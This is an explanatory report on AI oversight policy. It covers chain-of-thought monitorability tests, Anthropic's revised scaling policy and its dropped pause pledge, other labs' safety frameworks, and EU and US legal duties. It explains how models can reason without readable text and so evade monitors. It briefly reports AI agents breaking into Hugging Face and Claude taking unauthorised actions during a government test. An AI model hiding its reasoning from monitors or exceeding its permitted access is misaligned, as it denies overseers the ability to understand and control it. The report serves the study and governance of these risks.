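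Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. A test might measure how well another model can follow the written reasoning, how much a model can do without writing any, or whether changing the reasoning changes the answer. Developers could also plant misbehaviour in simulated tasks and count how often a monitor catches it. Korbak and colleagues said that once credible tests existed, companies should publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its testing.

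The last request was to weigh these results when deciding whether to train or release a model. A company considering an architecture without readable reasoning might decide against it, or go ahead and explain why. If monitorability fell during training, the company might go back to an earlier saved version. A company that tested often would have to repeat fairly little training, but one that tested only at the end might have to repeat much of the run.

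The researchers did not ask for a ban or a minimum score. They accepted that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile if training on the reasoning text made a model much safer. They also made no recommendation on showing the text to users, because public embarrassment might push companies to train models to make it look harmless. These choices made the appeal easier to sign but harder to enforce, because a company could weigh the evidence, choose the less readable model and still have done what the researchers asked.

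### Which developers acted on it

OpenAI has the clearest public record. In December 2025, it introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and some of the code so that other developers could use them. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that OpenAI had also reaffirmed a commitment not to train directly on the reasoning text of its frontier models.

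Some measures take less work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to score whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text covers the steps needed to reach the answer. The effort required is therefore a poor excuse for not measuring at all. Nobody seems to have compared the system cards of all the major developers, so it is unclear how many of them publish such results.

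According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, both OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning text to the AI graders that help set rewards in some training runs. At Anthropic, the affected models included Mythos and Opus 4.6. OpenAI investigated its own lapse and found no sign that it had damaged monitorability, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed. A company can still break a voluntary norm by accident, and outsiders will learn of it only if the company looks for the error and publishes what it finds.

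OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is a test case for the request to weigh the results. The company reported that Astra was less monitorable than its earlier models, and released it anyway. As quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model was aligned. OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability and published the results, as the 2025 paper requested, but because it did not say what the limit was, nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to reaching it.

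### The dispute over Astra's design

In early September, press reports claimed that Astra used recurrent depth, and some safety researchers feared that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Pachocki had signed the appeal to report this kind of loss. Within hours, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" caused by confused reporting.

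In the earlier example, a factor of two means 200 steps between tokens instead of 100, far below 5,000. Several critics softened their views. Their main remaining worry was that a company that had looped the layers a little could easily loop them more.

OpenAI's chief scientist replied quickly and evidently thought it important to deny breaking the norm, which suggests that the norm had some influence. But everyone had to take the figure on trust. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compared the episode to arguing about a listed company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts.

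Depth would be fairly simple to audit. Developers choose the number of layers and the permitted number of loops before training begins, so an inspector with access to the design could check both while they were still easy to change. But monitorability can't be scored until there is a model to test. A depth limit, like a limit on training compute, would still be only a rough guide to danger.

There is good reason to decide early whether AI reasoning should stay readable. If companies build their tools and teams of agents around unreadable reasoning, they could find it very hard to return to text.

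### What a developer gives up

Storing intermediate reasoning as text is slow and expensive. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) explains that latent reasoning lowers running costs by replacing many written tokens with a few internal states. Developers can also make reasoning more readable without changing the architecture. OpenAI found in its December 2025 tests that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing power.

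Suppose a large model costs three units per token and needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, for a total of 3,000 units. A smaller model costs one unit per token but needs 4,000 tokens, for a total of 4,000. In this hypothetical case, a company that chose the smaller model would pay a third more per answer for a model that is easier to check, and its customers might not notice any difference.

In return for keeping reasoning readable, developers can use it to find faulty tests and catch models that exploit flaws in their training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, said the investigators relied heavily on reasoning text. A company that gave up readable reasoning would find its own failures harder to understand.

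Other ways of looking inside a model might replace some of what the company lost. Ferreira and colleagues compared how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question-answering tasks. Success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. This is encouraging for developers, who have full access, but less so for an outside auditor who sees only what the model writes. Detecting the use of a hint is also much simpler than detecting a complicated plan by an AI agent.

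Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks the norm is a mistake because readable reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. He calls strategies built on keeping it "definitely doomed". Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, with no replacement ready. Shavit's argument is stronger on design choices, since keeping the text readable for now doesn't stop anyone from developing other methods. Achiam's warning is more persuasive against companies that treat the text as their main defence. Korbak and colleagues had recommended monitoring it only as an addition to other safety research.

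### Whether the norm can survive competition

A company that drops readable reasoning keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the added risk. Each company therefore has a reason to abandon the norm, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept it. Companies have been able to resist this pressure so far partly because readable reasoning has also worked best. Resisting will be harder if a rival releases a clearly better model that reasons mostly in numbers instead of text.

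Some of the people working most closely on the problem want a firmer arrangement. Tomek Korbak, who had moved from AISI to OpenAI, hoped that leading companies would jointly commit never to train a frontier model that nobody could monitor. Jasmine Wang, another signatory of the 2025 paper, also called for a commitment across companies. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wanted to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into widely mandated standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

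Governments have only partly acted on this appeal. Constantin notes that under the European Union's code of practice, companies report on monitorability in a filing to the EU's AI Office. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help companies develop practices that could later become formal standards, but says AISI does not want to impose requirements. A shared standard would need to specify a test of monitorability and a limit on its loss, because a promise to "maintain monitorability" lets each company decide how much loss is acceptable.

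### The effect of better pretraining

Even a norm that every company followed might not keep reasoning readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and 14 colleagues, including Korbak and Pachocki, examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. Pretraining is the first and most general part of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

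The researchers used two indirect measures. One was how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought. The other was controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about how its reasoning text should look. A high score on either is a bad sign for monitoring, because the text may then reveal less about what the model is doing.

Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither this ability nor controllability is a perfect guide to monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers scale them up.

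They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of length n the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, a model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Developers want low perplexity because it generally comes with greater ability, but the same improvement lets a model do more before it has to write anything down.

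draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. A correlation does not prove that pretraining is the cause, since newer models differ in many ways, but the explanation is plausible. It also fits OpenAI's account of Astra, which blames the decline in monitorability mainly on greater ability and not on recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that the drop was too large for the previous trend to explain. For the norm's supporters, OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying one, because a company can give up a particular technique much more easily than it can give up better pretraining. Refusing to improve pretraining would amount to slowing the whole race.

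The evidence on reinforcement learning has already shifted. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes most reinforcement learning. By September, Korbak had reported that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. A company that had relied on the March result would have expected further training to help. In December, AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

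Developers may be able to improve monitorability as well as preserve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to be monitorable worked across several settings, including on models whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The method also requires more of developers than the original advice did, because they must deliberately train for readable reasoning rather than just avoid damaging it. A norm that only covers avoiding damage would leave this option out.

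How much time remains depends on which tasks people most need to monitor. A model's growing ability to reason without text matters less if a dangerous task, such as a long cyberattack, still takes far more steps than the model can perform without writing them down. Korbak and colleagues thought many severe risks would probably involve such tasks, but not all would, especially once people trust AI with decisions it can get wrong without much reasoning.

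Companies could track this margin by publishing how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can complete without written reasoning, as draganover urges all frontier developers to do. OpenAI has published both this relationship and its perplexity figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The figures could serve as an early warning because a developer can measure perplexity at the end of pretraining, before spending anything on reinforcement learning. If the result suggested that the finished model could do dangerous work without writing down its reasoning, the company could still add training for readability, prepare other monitors or decide not to continue.

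## Anthropic's pledge to pause training

By the time a finished model looks dangerous, its developer has already spent the money to build it and may have rivals only weeks behind. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out in advance what a company will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to stop developing and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026.

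### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

The 2023 policy consisted mainly of if-then rules based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and against theft of its weights. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell what such advanced models would need. If the next level's protections were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

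Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment covered training because a model can do harm before its release, for example if somebody steals the weights or the developer's own staff give the model too much freedom.

Anthropic had to test often enough that a model could not go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests. It measured growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase. The 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. That would fit well with the October 2024 version's interval of one test per fourfold increase, because a model with a sixfold buffer at one test would still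 have a 1.5-fold buffer at the next.

Anthropic could not measure the sixfold buffer with any confidence. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) lists this among several shortcomings. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it try several times, so they could have underestimated its abilities. The company judged that none of this had created much risk. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It also allowed six months of improvements to a trained model between full assessments, instead of three, because rushing had made the tests worse.

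That was a fair reason, but at the pace of progress METR has measured, a longer interval also lets much more change through.

### From test to decision

The threshold for biological weapons had the most effect on what Anthropic built. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that answers exam questions may still be little help in a laboratory, so the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

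Given this doubt, Anthropic acted as if its models had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it turned on the level 3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not need to pause. In its announcement of the 2026 changes, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop the safeguards.

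Anthropic introduced a threshold for models' ability to do AI research in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining the main risks from a model that pursued harmful goals of its own and how it had reduced those risks.

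By the time Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. On 10 February 2026, it announced that the next model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would have liked, and published the sabotage report anyway. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy removed the threshold.

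Outsiders therefore got something close to the analysis that Anthropic would have had to produce if a model had crossed the threshold, although the company never had to say that one had. It had a reason to avoid saying so, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself saw this incentive as a fault in the old policy, because finding that a model had reached a high threshold could oblige the company to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work.

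### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For example, Anthropic will at least keep its level 3 protections, but it now only recommends that the industry protect against theft by the most capable governments. The old policy had included a similar standard among Anthropic's own future duties.

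The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. Some are specific enough to check. In February, the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic itself judged that it had reached this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with outside searches from April to September, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

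Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its public models and on internal models that could pose much greater risks. Each report must explain why the company believes the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model above the policy's main AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

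Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, but came to see it more favourably. They especially value the reports on internal models, because a model can be dangerous before its release and no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. They also think an honest statement of what Anthropic will do is better than a promise it would break. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits the danger but defends the release would attract much less attention than a broken promise. They suggest easy additions, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals and a board vote before the release of very capable models.

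### What can still delay a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's list of versions (2026). Its promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those above the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
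|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
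| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No required delay |

The last row follows from the others, though the policy doesn't list it as a scenario. One careless competitor close behind is enough to cancel both promises to delay. Anthropic considers a race with such competitors likely enough to prepare for, so the policy requires least in the situation the company is most worried about. If competitors are a major reason for going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

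Anthropic can also pause whenever it wants. Readers of version 3.0 had found this unclear, so in April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has seriously considered a pause in such a case.

The rules for internal use mostly require disclosure. After Anthropic determines that a model it already uses internally could pose much greater risks than those it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model could do a great deal of research in that time. The officer must approve relevant decisions about development and deployment, but the policy sets no fixed point in a training run when work must stop until a test is complete.

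These promises depend heavily on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice since February. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation of research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work.

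In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That comes close to the policy's threshold but doesn't settle whether it has been crossed, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and the policy refers to AI's abilities as a whole. A cautious company could still treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did with biology. Under the policy, Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

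### The argument about pausing alone

Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because a company that stops alone may make the world less safe. If it paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade governments and rivals to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards by itself. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that stopping the most capable government hackers was not yet possible.

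A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put rough numbers on the argument. Suppose the chance that AI turns out well is 80% if the careful company leads and 60% if somebody else does. If the careful company stops for good and nobody follows, the chance falls by 20 percentage points.

The critics think a pause might persuade governments and other companies to act because it would involve a sacrifice. By the same calculation, if a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 90%, stopping for good would be worthwhile only if it had at least a two-in-three chance of causing that slowdown. A short pause with a one-in-ten risk of losing the lead would need only a one-in-six chance of persuading the others.

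Judging by these extra numbers, which are invented, Anthropic's argument seems much stronger against an indefinite pause than against a pause of a few weeks. The old pledge could have led to either, depending on how long the safeguards took to build. The calculation also assumes that the company is right that it is more careful than its rivals. Every company may believe this about itself, in which case none of them will pause.

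Critics valued the old pledge because it did not seem to depend on anybody else. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts argued that companies should treat the promise to pause as "a genuine and unilateral red line". A promise that depends on competitors gives each company a reason to wait for the others. It is also harder to check, because an outsider would have to know how far ahead Anthropic was and how good its rivals' safeguards were.

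Anthropic's original pledge was less absolute than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not correct the widespread belief that the pledge was binding, and it lost some people's trust when it dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the change, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

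A pledge to pause with an exception for emergencies requires the company to explain why it is going ahead. Under version 3.4, the company goes ahead unless it can show that one of a few special situations exists. Losing the requirement to explain matters, even if both policies would have led to the same decision in a close race.

### Four companies that weakened their promises

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts used this evidence, organised into 37 indicators, to grade the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades.

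Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Four of the nine companies had not published one. The grades depend heavily on the judgement of experts chosen by the institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute also could not verify what companies said about themselves. The finding about pauses is easier to check because it concerns the wording of published policies, and the change in Anthropic's policy is beyond dispute.

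The other three cases differ in degree. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do. Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. The index says only that Meta had "backslided". The reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks across the industry, but the index does not show that the other companies were following Anthropic's example.

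Safeguards at release do little about the risks a model poses during development. OpenAI told the institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute wants OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use begins. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover internal use and the danger of a model pursuing harmful goals. But the institute could not identify anyone there, apart from the executives, with the power to stop a deployment. On this evidence, neither company has a firm rule that would stop a training run regardless of what its competitors or leaders wanted.

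### Has a framework ever stopped a training run?

There seems to be no public case of a company stopping a training run because a model crossed a threshold in its framework. Companies have paused training for other reasons. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

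These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt training without immediately ceasing to be competitive. They are poor evidence that frameworks work, because the companies acted after something had gone wrong. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

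Anthropic came closer to the original idea on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to secure the weights better and improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

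Delaying training until safeguards are good enough is what Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy. But Amodei did not say that the current policy required the delay, or name a threshold that the next model was expected to cross. Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay, and it will decide when it has met the standard. The decision suggests that its leaders take the risk seriously, but it does not show that a written framework can make a reluctant company stop.

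Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a fake pause unlikely because an employee would expose it. An inspector could settle the question by comparing the company's computing schedule from before the decision with how it used its machines in November and December. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees, and these evaluators may be able to make the comparison.

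If the delay is real, it tests the claim that a company loses too much by pausing alone. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. However, the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a price can move in one day for many reasons.

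Amodei still opposes a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called it "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. He wants governments to slow the whole field. Earlier that year, more than 1,100 employees of four leading companies had asked the US government for help with this in an open letter, which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed.

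Anthropic had already proposed an international slowdown in June. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not believe the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The Future of Life Institute objected on more practical grounds that such proposals from the companies did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic now plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, EconoTimes, 2026).

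Amodei's November proposals are more specific and include a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. The law closely resembles the pledge that Anthropic gave up in February, but it would also bind the company's competitors. Tests often cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold, which made the pledge so hard to apply and would still be a problem for legislators.

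## Where legal duties begin in Europe and the United States

Neither the European Union nor any American state has adopted a law like the one Amodei proposed, which would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds. Their existing laws on frontier models mostly require companies to assess risks and report them. Unlike Anthropic's promises to delay, these duties still apply when a competitor is careless, but they start at different times. Officials can ask questions while a training run can still be changed if the duty starts when the company plans the run, but they can only find out what went wrong if it starts with an injury.

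| Duty | What starts it | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU: notify the European Commission of a very large model | The developer knows that training will pass 10²⁵ operations, or it does pass them | Planning or training |
| EU: assess and reduce major risks, and secure the model | Passing the threshold or selling the model in Europe, depending on who interprets the law | Disputed |
| California: publish a safety framework | Starting to train a model with over 10²⁶ operations, for companies with revenue above $500 million | Training |
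| California: summarise risks from internal use for the state | Internal use, normally every three months | Internal deployment |
| California: publish a report on a new model | Making the model available to outsiders | Release |
| California: report a critical incident within 15 days | Discovering the incident, which in most cases must have hurt somebody | After harm |
| New York: report a critical incident within 72 hours | The same kind of discovery, from January 2027 | After harm |
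| Illinois: undergo an independent audit | The calendar, once a year from 2028 | Any |

### Early notice in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. Training produces a model, which becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to endanger public safety or disrupt the European market as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

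The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. Companies usually learn this early, because they plan training runs and allocate computing power in advance, as noted in *Recital 112*, an explanatory note to the Act reprinted by Mishcon de Reya. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total computing power before a large pretraining run begins.

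Suppose a company decides on 1 March to pretrain a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training starts on 1 April and uses 10²⁴ operations a day. The model will pass the threshold on 10 April, but the company knows on 1 March that it will, so the notice is due by 15 March, 17 days before training starts. If the company could wait until the model passed the threshold, the notice would be due by 24 April, when 40% of the pretraining would be done.

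This is one of the earliest legal duties that any Western government has placed on private AI research, but it is light. The company does not need permission to continue, and its notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. Officials learn that a large model is coming but very little about what it will be able to do. They can use the time to talk informally with the company, which the Commission encourages during training.

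*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the heavier duties. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its computers against attack.

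It is less clear when these duties begin. Recital 97, another of the explanatory notes, ties the obligations for general-purpose models to the moment a company places one on the market. Under the Commission's guidance, the systemic-risk duties apply once a model meets the threshold, which in the example would be 10 April, months before anyone could buy it. The two statements are consistent if the Commission is referring to models that developers intend to sell in Europe, and it does describe the duty to notify in those terms. Neither statement explains how the duties apply to a model that a company intends to keep for itself.

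Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. A recall has no effect on a model that the company has never released.

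### The research exclusions

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of the articles that decide what the Act covers. Article 2(1) lists who the Act applies to. For general-purpose models, these are companies that place a model on the European market. The list for AI systems is longer and includes companies that put a system into service, organisations in the EU that use one, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU.

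Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but the Act still covers tests in real-world conditions.

The exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on a project's purpose, while the one in Article 2(8) depends on timing. A university that trains a model only to study how neural networks store facts can rely on Article 2(6) for as long as the study lasts. A company building a chatbot can rely on Article 2(8), but only until it launches the product. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it left both exclusions unchanged.

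### Does internal use count?

Neither exclusion deals clearly with internal deployment, in which a company uses a finished model only in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI. He is most concerned about companies using their best models to design the next ones, because people might become unable to understand or control the result.

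Pistillo finds four phrases in Article 2(1) that could bring internal use under the Act.

| Phrase | How it could apply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Putting into service" | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", such as giving it to staff in a European office | Covers systems, not models |
| "Placing on the market" | The definition includes supply for use in a commercial activity, even free of charge, and a company's own business is commercial | Stretches the ordinary meaning of the words |
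| "Deployers" located in the EU | A deployer is anyone using a system under their own authority, which could include a company's European staff | Covers systems, not models |
| "Output" used in the EU | An American company could run a research system at home and send the results to European colleagues | Covers systems, and the company could keep the results out of Europe |

Article 55 applies only to models, not to systems, and a system can fall under the Act and still carry hardly any duties. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The Act's high-risk list covers areas such as policing and critical infrastructure, and an AI that helps to write training code does not obviously belong on it. So bringing an internal system under the Act achieves little unless the model inside it also counts as on the market.

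Opponents of coverage can therefore argue that the Act does not apply to a model that stays in the laboratory. Article 2(1) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, and the Act's definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a model on its own. To get useful research out of it, they build a system that connects it to code, data and computing power. Under Recital 97, a company's model should count as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Otherwise, he adds, the Act would perversely cover specialised AI inside a company but not the more capable general models that could do the most damage.

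This is his best argument, but it has a weakness that he mentions only in a footnote. Under the same recital, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. Anyone who relies on the recital to cover internal models has to accept this exception too. The Commission uses much the same test. It considers internal use to count as placing a model on the market "at least" if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

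Under that test, a model that decides which European customers get a refund is covered, and one that tidies up meeting notes probably isn't. AI research is harder to classify. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for a company's next product, its work looks essential to that product, and will look more so as AI takes over more of the research. The company could answer that the product does not exist yet and that its engineers could have written the code themselves. The argument for coverage seems slightly stronger for a model that does most of a company's research, and weak for one that only assists. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter.

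The rules cover an internal model more clearly if it comes from the same pretraining run as a model already on sale. The Commission treats every version that a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so an improved version that only staff can use is part of a model already on the market. Coverage is less clear for a model from a new pretraining run, which is awkward because companies often expect the biggest jump in ability from a new run.

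The same rule can also delay compliance. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission accepts that a later release may have the same deadline if it comes from an older training run.

### Scientific research or product development?

A company whose internal model falls under Article 2(1) might still claim the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). Pistillo thinks the exemption is too narrow for most such claims, because the AI must be both developed and used solely for science. A general model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify.

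Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, which relaxes some of its rules for scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product development. The distinction therefore depends on the scale of the work as well as its purpose.

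In AI, this would protect the study of "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can examine the behaviour safely. It would also protect much of the research into how models work internally. It would not protect efforts to use chips more efficiently or to improve how a company trains its products.

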